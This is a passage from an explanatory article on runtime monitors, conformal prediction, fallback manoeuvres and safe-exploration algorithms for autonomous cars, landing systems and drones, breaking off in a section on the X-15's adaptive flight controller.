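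Five networks take about five times as much computing as one. Monte Carlo dropout, which needs less computing, runs a single network several times with random units switched off and measures the spread of the results. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) describes both methods as practical approximations, because exact calculations are often infeasible for deep networks.

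Disagreement within an ensemble can give a useful but unreliable warning. In *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), the spread of planned trajectories rose before a simulated collision, but the system failed to predict some other dangerous situations, possibly because its training had covered them poorly. That explanation is worrying because an ensemble should reveal poor coverage. Models trained on the same data can make the same mistakes, as copies of a single network can.

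### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Another approach ignores the prediction and measures how unusual the input is. The simplest detectors compute the input's distance from the average training input, in standard deviations. This fails for the braking policy. Half of its training pedestrians stood still and half crossed at 2 to 4 m/s, so if the crossing speeds were evenly spread, the average speed was 1.5 m/s. The detector would therefore rate a pedestrian walking at an ordinary 1.4 m/s as almost exactly average, although nobody in training moved at that speed.

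A detector that estimates the density of the training data would find this gap, but density estimates get worse as the number of variables grows. An *autoencoder* is a network that learns to compress inputs and reconstruct them, and a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar input. But autoencoders can reconstruct unfamiliar inputs too well, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) points out. The paper tested eight detectors against nine kinds of disturbance on a learned policy for a simulated lunar lander. Several detectors reliably found corrupted observations and sudden changes of regime, but delayed observations and changes in the effects of actions remained hard to detect. A delayed camera image of a street, for example, looks normal but shows where everyone was a moment ago.

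Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured how well such detectors work for an aircraft that looks for a runway with a camera. They trained a neural network on images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. It was wrong on 20.2% of the test images by a strict standard for locating the runway. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the operating domain. A second looked for unusual brightness, saturation, detail or edges in the image. A third compared the network's internal activity with its activity during correct detections in training. The percentages below are shares of all the test images.

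| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Unusual image | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Network activity | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the three monitors caught about half of the network's errors, but they also rejected 40.8% of the images. The errors they caught made up 9.7% of all images, compared with 8.2% if the same number of images had been rejected at random. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images that passed all three monitors.

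The monitors did better when Dario and colleagues degraded the images. With the strongest artificial noise, the network failed on 81.6% of the images, and the unusual-image monitor rejected every one. The network-activity monitor, the most selective on ordinary images, caught errors on only 4.7% of all images. Both monitors missed many errors under some degradations. With a medium "frosted" blur, the network failed on 38.6% of the images, and the two monitors together missed errors on 27.5% of all images.

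In driving, too, unfamiliarity is an imperfect sign of error. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tried to predict when a network that maps lanes from camera images would have an average error of more than half a metre. They scored monitors by AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen bad frame than to a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On 4,439 frames, detectors of unfamiliar activity inside the network scored 0.64 to 0.73. A monitor trained on examples of errors, using only the network's output, scored 0.825. This is a good reason to train monitors on failures, but engineers can only use failures they have already seen.

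### A margin from 99 past errors

A monitor also needs a measure of how far a stated uncertainty can be trusted. A model is *calibrated* if events to which it assigns a probability of 90% happen 90% of the time, so its 90% margins should contain the true value nine times out of ten. A forecast can be calibrated without being useful. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who forecasts the yearly average chance of rain every day. A good forecast is also *sharp*, which means that its margins are narrow.

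*Conformal prediction* uses the past errors of any model to set a calibrated margin around its predictions. For example, an engineer whose network predicts where pedestrians will be in two seconds might accept a 5% chance that the true position lies outside the margin.

1. Collect 99 pedestrians whom the network did not see in training, and measure the distance between each predicted and actual position.
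2. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
3. Compute the rank (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where n is the number of errors and ε the accepted error rate. Here it is 100 × 0.95 = 95.
4. Take the 95th smallest error, say 1.4 m, and draw a circle of that radius around every new prediction.

If the next pedestrian is like the previous 99, the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors. It exceeds the 95th smallest of the old errors only if it is one of the five largest overall, which has a probability of 5%.

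The argument holds for any distribution of errors and any network, though a bad network gets a wide margin. It needs at least 19 past errors to give a finite margin for a 5% error rate, and at least 999,999 for a rate of one in a million.

The 5% is also an average over the sets of past errors that the engineer might have collected. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tests this on 49,787 recorded trajectories of road vehicles, with a target of 90% and 1,000 past errors per trial. Coverage averaged 90.1%, but only 55% of the sets gave a margin that reached 90%. Widening the margin from 24 to about 26 m raised that share above 99%. The margins are this wide because the predictor assumed that each vehicle would keep its speed and heading for six seconds. They are calibrated, but a car that stayed 24 m from every predicted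 position could hardly drive in traffic.

### When the next error is not like the last

Treating all 100 places as equally likely assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that the errors would be just as probable in any other order. Distribution shift violates this assumption. If the 99 errors come from dry days and the next pedestrian is running through rain, the new error is more likely to be among the largest.

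Some shifts matter more than others. In the same recorded trajectories, moving from Boston to Singapore hardly changed the errors. But a margin based on vehicles driving straight covered only 66.9% of turning vehicles, so its failure rate was about three times the intended 10%. A correction for distribution shift restored coverage to 90.5% by widening the margin from 20 to 30 m, but the engineer has to specify in advance how large the shift may be.

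Most of the good results come from tests whose calibration and test data had the same source. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, enlarged the boxes that two networks drew around runways. The target was for 70% of the boxes to contain the whole runway, and 73.9–77.1% did. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026), coverage stayed above 90% on 567 scenarios from Waymo's recordings, which came from the same pool as the calibration scenarios.

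*Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) reports more encouraging results, with coverage averaging 90.9% on five pedestrian scenes, each left out of training in turn. However, half of the data from each left-out scene was used to set the margin for that scene, so the scene was new only to the network. This approach would work for a company that records traffic in a new city before opening a service there, but not for a car in its first hailstorm. In another test, a margin set on slow traffic covered 99.8% of fast traffic, which is easier to predict.

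### A warning for test pilots

Conformal prediction suits flight testing, because test pilots fly manoeuvres to find out how an aircraft behaves. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that signals the pilot to abort before the aircraft reaches a limit. They tested it in simulation on one manoeuvre, in which the pilot applies the rudder one way and then the other, for a second each. They counted a flight as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g.

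They simulated the manoeuvre again and again, each time with different aerodynamic parameters from a plausible range, until they had 50 unsafe flights. From each of these they took the readings 0.25 seconds before the limit. A simple linear model uses the last three readings to predict the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead. The monitor then computes

score = (distance to the nearest unsafe example)² − (distance to the nearest safe example)²

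so a low score means danger. Conformal prediction sets the threshold. For a miss rate of at most 10%, the rank is 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, rounded up to 46. The monitor therefore alerts whenever the score is no higher than the 46th smallest score among the 50 unsafe examples. With 50 examples, the lowest miss rate it can guarantee is 1 in 51, or about 2%.

Feldman and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten sets of 50 unsafe flights and tested the monitors on 500 new trajectories. The average miss rate stayed below the chosen limit across the range they tried, and the monitor usually raised no alarm on safe flights. It beat three of the four alternatives, but not a simpler monitor that predicted the sideways acceleration and compared it with the acceleration limit. The more general method is therefore useful mainly where nobody can write the safety limit as a formula.

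The guarantee covers missed alerts but not false ones. It also assumes that the real aircraft's parameters come from the same range as the simulated ones, and a test flight may be the first sign that they do not. A person takes about a quarter of a second to react to a simple signal, so with only that much warning, the pilot would just be starting to respond as the aircraft reached the limit. An automatic abort would make better use of the warning.

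### Fog at Charlotte

*From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) describes a landing system developed with Airbus that finds runway corners in camera images and estimates the uncertainty of each. On familiar data, the uncertainties were well calibrated. In fog at Charlotte Douglas airport, which differed from the training data, the system failed in several frames, and the stated uncertainty did not consistently reflect this. The network had learned how large its errors usually were only in conditions like those in training. The aircraft's navigation software weights each sensor by its stated uncertainty, so it would give the camera too much weight when the camera was wrong.

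The main objection to all these methods is that a monitor that relies on the network's own confidence misses confident errors. These are the dangerous ones, because a planner can already slow down for a doubtful detection. Studies outside transport support the objection. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) found that classifiers that decline to answer when unsure became confidently wrong as distribution shift increased. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite images, discarding the least confident 10% of results stopped improving accuracy under severe shift and sometimes reduced it. For the detectors that cars use to locate objects in three dimensions, *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) reports that corrupted sensor data undid most of the benefit of standard calibration. A correction that accounted for how familiar the input was did consistently better.

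Many crashes have causes other than perception errors. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) analyses simulated collisions of a learned driving system called DiffusionDrive. In 95.9% of them, the system had detected the other road user but handled the situation badly. A monitor that checked only whether the car could see the threat would probably have missed most of these collisions.

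The objection is much weaker against a check that uses outside knowledge. Valentin and colleagues adapted one from satellite navigation. Their network predicts the image positions of four runway corners. This gives eight numbers, two more than the six needed to describe the aircraft's position and orientation, so software can test whether the corners are consistent with each other. It finds the position and orientation that fit best, calculates where the corners should appear, and compares the differences between the calculated and predicted positions with the stated uncertainties. In one case, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. No possible position of the aircraft fitted all four corners, so the check rejected the result. When they introduced the same error into their validation images, the faulty cases were clearly separate from the normal ones.

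Overconfidence makes this check more sensitive, because the same mismatch is larger relative to a smaller stated uncertainty. But the check cannot detect errors that are consistent with each other. If the estimates of all four corners shift together, a wrong position may fit them perfectly. Cars have fewer objects of exactly known shape to compare with, and several robotaxis have driven into flooded roads. Low uncertainty is therefore weak evidence of safety, although high uncertainty is a good reason to act.

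### Slow down, hand over or stop

Slowing down is often the best first response for a car because a slower car can stop sooner and so doesn't have to predict as far ahead. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 8 m/s², a car needs 3 seconds to stop from 20 m/s but 1.5 seconds from 8 m/s. In the recorded trajectories, the calibrated margin grew from about 1 m for predictions half a second ahead to 27 m for predictions six seconds ahead.

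Handing over to a person also takes time. If a driver who has been reading needs ten seconds to understand the situation, a car at 30 m/s travels 300 m in that time, still controlled by a system that may be outside what it has learned. A remote operator can help a robotaxi, but also needs time to work out what is happening.

When a car should not continue, its usual last resort is a *minimal risk condition*, a stable state in which the car is normally at a standstill. The risk depends on where the car stops. Suppose a bend hides a stopped car until other drivers are 60 m away, and they take one second to react and then brake at 8 m/s². A driver at 50 km/h stops after 26 m. A driver at 108 km/h needs 86 m and hits the stopped car at about 74 km/h. *Automated vehicles* (2026) accordingly treats the hard shoulder as usually the least risky place to stop on a motorway. A car stopped in a motorway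 lane should try to reach the shoulder or rejoin the traffic, though moving again carries its own risks.

A stopped car can also endanger people who never come near it. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects reports of such cases. In 2023, around ten robotaxis stopped in traffic lanes and blocked the narrow streets of a San Francisco neighbourhood. In Austin in 2024, several pulled over in severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In 2026, another reportedly stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle. Each car had reduced its own risk of a collision, but a fallback designed only to reduce that risk will keep producing such cases.

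The fallback also depends on the perception that may have just failed. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre should not be called "minimal risk" if the vehicle performs it without analysing its surroundings. A car that pulls over blindly may hit a cyclist. The system therefore needs a simple independent sensor for the last few metres, or must start the manoeuvre while its main sensors still work.

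An aeroplane cannot stop in flight, because its wings produce lift only while they move through the air. Lift varies with the square of the speed, so slowing by 30% halves it unless the wing meets the air at a steeper angle, and beyond a certain angle the wing stalls. An aeroplane can fly in a holding circle, which gives fog time to clear or a person time to help, but when fuel runs low it has to land, possibly using the system that is in doubt.

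The best response during an approach therefore depends on which other landing aids are working. If the camera's reading conflicts with that of a working radio landing aid, the aircraft can ignore the camera. If the camera is the only guide left, the aircraft should climb away and divert to an airport with better weather, which is easier the earlier the doubt arises. The three monitors that Dario and colleagues combined raise so many false alarms that an aircraft that abandoned its approach at the first rejected image would almost never land. Waiting for several rejections in a row would help, but the aircraft loses height while it waits, and successive images of the same fog tend to be rejected together.

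A small drone with rotors can hover or descend on the spot. But hovering drains the battery within minutes, and descending may be unsafe because there may be a motorway below.

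## Can a machine explore without leaving what it knows to be safe?

Slowing down, handing over control and stopping help a machine avoid situations it has not learned to handle, but do not teach it to handle them. To learn, it has to collect data near the limits of what it can already handle. Constrained methods that learn from violations exceed those limits to collect this data. *Safe exploration* methods try to learn near the limits without exceeding them at any point in training. Their guarantees hold only if the assumptions they make about the danger before the first trial are correct.

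### From one safe setting to the next

The simplest case is a machine with one adjustable setting, such as how sharply a drone corrects a position error. An engineer wants to find a good setting without ever testing one whose safety value is below a limit h. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced an algorithm for this problem called SafeOpt. It starts from at least one safe setting and assumes that the safety value changes by at most L per unit of distance between settings, a property called *Lipschitz continuity*. A new setting x′ counts as safe if, for some setting x already in the safe set,

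(lower bound on the value at x) − L·|x − x′| ≥ h

Suppose h is 0, L is 4, and the value at setting 1 is at least 2. The value at 1.5 is then at least 2 − 4 × 0.5 = 0, so every setting from 1 to 1.5 is safe. The engineer tests 1.5 and measures 1.2. The value cannot fall below 0 within the next 1.2/4 = 0.3, so the safe range extends to 1.8. Earlier results showed that each setting was safe before the engineer tried it.

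If the value keeps falling at 1.6 per unit, as these two results suggest, the real limit is at 2.25. Each test at the edge covers 40% of the remaining distance, so the next two extend the range to 1.98 and 2.09. The range keeps getting closer to the limit but never crosses it. If noise means that repeated tests can only determine a value to within 0.2, the range stops growing at 2.125, where the value is 0.2.

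SafeOpt gets its upper and lower bounds from a Gaussian process, the kind of model that gave wider braking margins at untested road temperatures. In the original algorithm, the same value measures both safety and performance. SafeOpt considers two groups of safe settings for its next test: *maximisers*, which could still be the best, and *expanders*, which could enlarge the safe set if the test result reached their upper bound. It picks whichever setting in the two groups has the widest gap between its bounds.

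SafeOpt tests expanders because it may have to try mediocre settings before it can reach a very good one. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always tests the safe setting with the highest upper bound, running both on 100 random functions with 100 starting points each. Both methods very rarely tested an unsafe setting, but the simpler rule sometimes got stuck at a local peak because it never tried the low-valued settings at the boundary of the safe region.

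Sui and colleagues also proved that, with a probability the engineer chooses, every test is safe and the algorithm eventually finds a setting close to the best one it can safely reach. That setting may not be the best overall. In the same simulations, an ordinary optimiser with no safety limit found better settings than the safe methods could reach, but it also tested a number of unsafe ones.

### Thirty flights of a small drone

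Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) ran the first test on a real robot in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*. They tuned two *gains* in the controller of a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small four-rotor drone. These numbers set how strongly the drone responds to its position error and its speed along one horizontal axis. In each experiment, the drone had to move 1 m, and its score over 5 seconds reflected its errors and control effort. An unstable controller scores badly over that time, so a minimum score served as the safety limit.

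The algorithm chose from 10,000 combinations of gains, some of which were certain to make the drone crash. It began with a stable controller that performed poorly, tested gains close to it, searched more widely, and then concentrated on the most promising region. Performance never fell below the safety limit in the 30 experiments, and the final controller moved the drone quickly and smoothly. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which uses the same kind of model without a safety limit, would have started with gains that make the drone unstable.

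The theorem does not cover these flights, because it requires much wider bounds than the two standard deviations Berkenkamp and colleagues used. With their noise settings and a 5% chance of failure, the formula of Sui and colleagues puts the bounds more than 90 standard deviations from the prediction by the thirtieth test, which would have ruled out every new setting. A normally distributed value is more than two standard deviations below its mean 2.3% of the time, so 30 independent tests right at the limit of what the narrower bounds allow would have about a 50% chance of including an unsafe one. Many of the real tests were further inside that limit, so the risk was lower, but the theorem cannot be used to calculate how much lower.

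### A way back

Each of the drone's experiments started afresh, so a poor choice of gains affected only one flight. A vehicle that explores its surroundings, however, has to make each decision from wherever the last one left it, so it can get stuck in a state that does it no damage. For example, a wheeled robot might roll unharmed down a steep slope into a hollow, then be unable to climb out and continue exploring.

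Moldovan and Abbeel therefore proposed in 2012 that a robot should explore only with policies that let it recover, with high probability, from any state it visits. Sui and colleagues point out that a safe policy does not always exist, and that the algorithms are far more complex and have no guarantee of converging. In 2016, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause published SafeMDP, which applied SafeOpt's gradual expansion to robots that have to travel between the places they test.

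These methods typically assume that the robot goes where it steers. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and sets three conditions for a safe state. The state must be harmless, the robot must be able to get back from it to the initial safe set, and the robot must be able to reach it, both without passing through a harmful state. Random motion makes the second and third conditions much harder to meet. Suppose the way back is a 50-step path beside a drop, and the robot has a 1% chance of skidding off at each step. The path would be safe if the robot never skidded, but with this chance of skidding the robot falls on about 40% of its returns.

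A *Lyapunov function* can identify a region from which a machine can return safely to rest. It measures how far the machine is from rest, much as height measures how far a ball is from the bottom of a bowl. If the controller reduces this value at every step from every state inside one of the function's contour lines, the machine stays inside that line and comes to rest.

Suppose a drone's controller halves the tilt e at each step, apart from an unknown error of at most 0.02e² degrees. The Lyapunov function e² then decreases whenever 0.5e + 0.02e² < e, which is true for any tilt below 25 degrees. If flights within that region show that the error is at most 0.01e², the region grows to 50 degrees.

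Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues developed this idea in 2017 for dynamics learned with a Gaussian process. Data from inside the safe region improve the model and the policy, and the better model makes it possible to certify a larger region as safe. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, note two practical drawbacks: the method relies on someone resetting the system by hand at every time step, and it has to divide the state space into a grid.

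### Handing back control while the budget lasts

Wendl and colleagues' own algorithm, SOOPER, uses a cautious policy as the way back, so it does not need to map a safe region. Engineers first train this *prior policy* in a simulator or on recorded data. It must keep the expected cost within the budget under every model of the vehicle that is plausible at the start. SOOPER then trains a more ambitious policy, which controls the vehicle as long as

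(cost so far) + γᵗ·Q(s,a) < d

where d is the cost budget and γᵗ discounts costs that come after step t. Q(s,a) is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the vehicle takes the proposed action a and then follows the prior policy. If the sum reaches the budget, the prior policy takes over. The estimate comes from an ensemble of neural networks that predict how the vehicle moves. At each predicted step, SOOPER adds a penalty proportional to the disagreement between the networks.

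Ignoring discounting, suppose the budget is 10 and a small race car has already incurred a cost of 4. The ambitious policy steers towards a gap between two tyres. The networks predict a further cost of 3, and a penalty for disagreement between their predictions adds 4. The total of 11 exceeds the budget, so the prior policy takes over and drives the long way round. After more drives near the gap, the predictions differ less and the penalty falls to 2. The total is now 9, which is within the budget, so the car may continue towards the gap.

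The ambitious policy trains inside the learned model, where crashes do no harm. A simulated drive ends as soon as the rule would hand over control, and the policy then receives a deliberately low estimate of the reward that the prior policy would have earned from there. It therefore learns to avoid the handover when it can earn more by driving on safely. Ordinary reinforcement learning can do this without a Lagrange multiplier to adjust. SOOPER is pessimistic about the harm that could come from visiting an unfamiliar state, but it also adds a bonus for visiting states where the networks disagree, because new data from those states would improve the model.

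Wendl and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode with high probability. They also bounded the *regret*, the total reward lost during learning compared with the best safe policy. If the term for the complexity of the dynamics stays roughly constant, this bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the bound on the average loss per episode falls to a tenth when there are 100 times as many episodes. Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only the final policy, so performance could be poor for a long time before learning finished.

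The tests of SOOPER covered five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a race car, with five random seeds each. The prior policies had trained on inaccurate physics; the race car's training model, for example, ignored the interaction between tyres and road. SOOPER stayed within budget throughout learning on all five tasks, and it matched or beat every other method that also did so. It also stayed within budget with random errors of up to 0.25 in actions that range from −1 to 1, although its prior policies had trained without such errors.

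The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that made 60 decisions a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car earned about twice as much reward after training as with the prior policy, and its cost stayed within budget throughout. A second version started from a prior policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps, roughly ten minutes of driving, and also improved without exceeding the budget.

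The car may still have touched a tyre in these experiments. Each collision was scored by the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch added little to the total, and the guarantee limits only the expected total. That guarantee is enough for a toy car but not for a car on a public road. Wendl and colleagues list guarantees for particular states as future work.

### Many models or none left to rule out

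SOOPER adds a penalty for uncertainty to a single average prediction. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that such penalties can make a policy too cautious. Its algorithm randomly samples several complete models from the plausible ones, and runs a policy only if every sampled model predicts a safety cost below a slightly reduced budget. As data accumulate, the algorithm adjusts the models to fit, and more policies meet this condition.

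The algorithm also replaces the exploration bonus with a minimum amount of uncertainty that each drive must encounter. If the policy with the highest reward already meets the minimum, the algorithm uses that policy. If no safe policy can meet it, little is left to learn and exploration stops. This avoids having to choose a bonus size. That choice also affected SOOPER. In one of its simulated tasks, too small a bonus left the safe region unexplored and too large a bonus wasted drives.

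In simulations of a pendulum and a pole on a cart, the algorithm stayed within the limit throughout training, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded it in both. On a real race car, Vignola and colleagues again improved on the starting policy without exceeding the limit, though they used only three random seeds.

The safety proof requires enough random models for at least one to be close to the truth, and that number grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With a 5% chance of failure and a moderate bound on the error of the initial model (a norm of 2), the formula requires at least 160 models for two variables and nearly 490,000 for six. The proof does not cover the race car, whose policy received 45 numbers at each step and relied on an ensemble of neural networks. Vignola and colleagues say that far fewer models are enough in practice, and their experiments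 support this. Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich co-wrote this paper and those on SOOPER, SafeOpt and the drone experiments, so it would be valuable for independent groups to repeat the hardware tests.

Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, ask how far exploration can go if the machine must never break a constraint, even once. Their model lists every possible next state for each combination of state and action. The algorithm repeats three steps:

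1. Find the largest zone of states and actions in which the machine can stay safe whichever listed outcome occurs.
2. Try everything in the zone and replace each list with the outcome that occurred.
3. Outside the zone, delete any outcome that would require the dynamics to change faster than the assumed limit.

For example, suppose an action inside the zone moves the machine to position 5. If the limit is 2 and an action outside the zone is one unit away, that action must lead to somewhere between 3 and 7. The algorithm deletes all other outcomes, which may bring the action into the zone. Exploration ends at an *equilibrium*, when the machine can learn nothing new about the model from inside the zone and cannot enlarge the zone using the current model.

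Yang and colleagues proved that the zone never shrinks, and that it can grow only if data from inside it rule out some possibilities outside it. Every method of this kind therefore needs an assumption about continuity. Without one, a thousand safe tests at settings up to 1.5 would not show whether 1.51 is safe.

### When the smoothness is wrong

In the first example, the engineer assumed that the safety value falls by at most 4 per unit. If it actually falls by 6 per unit just beyond setting 1, the value at 1.5 is −1, and the first expansion leads to an unsafe test. Data from the safe region may not reveal the mistake. A wing's lift, for example, increases steadily with its angle to the air until the wing stalls, and then drops. An engineer who estimated the rate of change from flights at moderate angles would get no hint of the stall.

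The obvious remedy, assuming a faster rate of change than seems likely, can stop exploration almost entirely. Yang and colleagues varied the assumed limit on this rate for a simulated object that can speed up or slow down along a line. The true limit was 1.73.

| Assumed limit | Rounds of exploration | Share of the true safe zone found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
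| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

An overestimate of 10% only slowed exploration down, while an overestimate of 16% left nearly 99% of the zone undiscovered. The simulation's coarse grid is probably part of the reason, because an expansion shorter than the grid spacing adds nothing. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with an overestimate and lowering it until exploration makes progress, without going below the true value. But an engineer who does not know the true value cannot tell when to stop, and may be tempted to keep lowering the estimate until the method works.

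### Bounds, starting points and a world that stays the same

The proofs also require *calibrated uncertainty*, meaning that the truth lies within the bounds everywhere and throughout learning. The practical versions use two standard deviations or the disagreement within an ensemble, and neither guarantees this. If SOOPER's networks all wrongly predict that the car will grip on a wet patch, their disagreement adds almost nothing to the estimated cost, and the prior policy takes over too late. A larger uncertainty penalty made SOOPER stay within budget more consistently in one simulated task, but it cannot help much if the networks hardly disagree.

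Safe exploration also needs a safe starting point. SafeOpt needs one safe setting, which an engineer can often find by hand. SOOPER needs a policy that is safe under every plausible model, which would be hard to build for a car in traffic. The amount of initial knowledge can also matter a lot. In the task with the moving object, Yang and colleagues gave the algorithm an exact model of a small region around the resting state. Exploration found 0.44% of the safe zone when the region's radius was 1, and all of it when the radius was 2. SOOPER was less sensitive to a weak start. In a simulated navigation task, it reached the best performance from each of three prior policies with different degrees of caution, although all three were already safe.

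Finally, the proofs assume a *fixed environment*. SafeOpt never widens its bounds once data have narrowed them, and Vignola and colleagues' algorithm keeps only what is consistent with all its earlier bounds. This is efficient if nothing changes. But suppose the engineer in the first example measures 0.4 at setting 2, and rain then lowers every value by 0.5. Setting 2 is now unsafe, but it stays on the list of safe settings. Worn brakes would have the same effect more slowly. A method could discard old data or widen its bounds over time, but it would then have to keep retesting settings it had already certified.

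The starting point is fixed, like the rest of the environment. Wendl and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues divide learning into episodes and return the vehicle to the start after each one. A person can carry a toy car back, but not an airliner. Both groups describe learning without resets as an open problem. None of the hardware tests involved other traffic or pedestrians, whose behaviour can change in response to the vehicle.

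### Safe regions on the far side of a gap

Suppose a drone's motors are safe below 5,000 revolutions per minute and above 6,000, but shake the frame apart in between. If SafeOpt starts in the lower range, it can never discover the upper one. To certify a speed above 6,000, it would need a safety value in the lower range so high that it could not fall to the limit anywhere on the way. That is impossible here because the speeds in between are unsafe. An engineer who suspects that the upper range is safe has to justify starting there by other means, such as a bench test.

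Safe policies can also be separated by unsafe ones. A car might be able to pass a tyre safely on the left or the right, while every policy halfway in between hits it. Vignola and colleagues therefore guarantee only a policy that is nearly optimal among those the algorithm can reach from the starting policies through a continuous series of safe ones. A larger safety margin can put more policies out of reach by closing a narrow passage between two safe regions.

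SOOPER's theorem has no such restriction, probably because the handover rule lets a car try the beginning of a new route without completing it. The car can steer a little to the right of the tyre, hand control to a prior policy that passes on the left, and go further next time as its model improves. This works as long as the car can turn back without exceeding the budget. If the only way to reach a better route would exceed the budget, SOOPER will not take it, and neither would the best safe policy.

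### What caution costs

One drawback of exploring this way is that it takes time. In the first example, about nine tests at the edge cover 99% of the distance from setting 1 to the real limit. If the engineer assumed that the value could fall by 16 per unit instead of 4, the same progress would take 44 tests. An engineer who knew the true rate, 1.6, would need only one. The drone needed 30 flights to tune two gains, and Wendl and colleagues note that this type of method can handle only a few parameters. With 100 possible values for each gain, ten gains would have 10²⁰ combinations, and a neural network has far more than ten parameters.

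Caution can also permanently limit what the machine learns to do. Yang and colleagues' algorithm found 95.78% of the safe zone for a vehicle steering around an obstacle, but only about 52% for a simulated pendulum. They suggest that either safe exploration cannot reach the rest of the pendulum's safe zone, or their approximate method failed to rule out some impossible outcomes. In either case, a policy confined to the discovered zone cannot use the rest.

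A good prior policy saves time as well as preventing accidents. Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the goal in a navigation task and compared two fallbacks for keeping the robot safe, a backup that only braked and SOOPER's prior policy, which had learned to reach the larger goal. Both kept the robot within its safety budget, but learning was slower with the brake because a stopped robot collects little useful data. Two versions that had to learn the main policy from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes, even though one had the prior policy as a fallback.

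Whether the guarantee is worth this drawback depends on the alternatives. Yang and colleagues point out that a machine does not need to explore safely if it can train in an accurate simulator or on a very large set of recorded data. Safe exploration is most useful when nobody has a good model but trials are short and easy to repeat. The drone met these conditions. Its manufacturer had not published how the onboard controller worked, and each trial took five seconds.

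## What happened when aircraft controllers learned in flight or between flights?

Test pilots explored in small steps long before anyone wrote an algorithm for it. The *flight envelope* is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads in which an aircraft can fly safely, and a new aircraft starts with a small one. Engineers choose a test point just outside the range already flown and predict how the aircraft will respond there. The pilot flies to that point, makes a small control input and comes back. If the measurements match the prediction, the team moves on to the next point; otherwise it corrects the model first.

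Suppose a model predicts that a wing vibration will shrink by 10% per cycle at 400 knots, 8% at 420 and 2% at 480. In test flights, it shrinks by 10% at 400 knots but only 7% at 420. If that trend continues, the vibration will stop shrinking at about 467 knots and grow at any higher speed. A crew that trusted the prediction and went straight from 400 to 480 knots could have lost the wing. As with SafeOpt, the method works only if the aircraft's behaviour changes gradually from one test point to the next.

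The X-15, a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968, took this process to the edge of space. ETHW's *The X-15 Project* lists comparing flight measurements with wind-tunnel results across the envelope among the project's research aims. In ordinary envelope expansion, the engineers learn, but the controller stays the same during a flight. On one of the three X-15s, the controller also adjusted itself in flight.

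### A gain at the edge of instability

A B-52 bomber released the X-15 at 45,000 feet. The X-15 could climb above 350,000 feet under rocket power and glide back in about 12 minutes. During the flight, the pressure of the oncoming air varied from almost nothing to nearly 1,900 pounds per square foot. A tail deflection that did nothing at the top of the climb could therefore turn the aircraft violently at lower altitudes.

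The controller's *gain* is how many degrees it moves the tail for each degree per second of error in the aircraft's rotation. The strength of the response depends roughly on the gain times the tail's effectiveness. If the effectiveness rises tenfold during re-entry, the gain should fall to a tenth. On two of the X-15s, the pilot selected the gains. The third, the X-15-3, had Honeywell's MH-96, an adaptive controller that set its own gains.

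NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how it worked. The MH-96 first converted the pilot's stick position into a desired rate of rotation, which built up smoothly with a time constant of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. It subtracted the measured rate, multiplied the difference by the gain and moved the tail accordingly. A separate circuit, the gain changer, filtered the controller's output to pick out the frequencies at which instability would first appear. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, write its input as

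y = |filtered output| − k_set

where k_set is the largest acceptable oscillation. When y was negative, the gain rose, and when y was positive, it fell.

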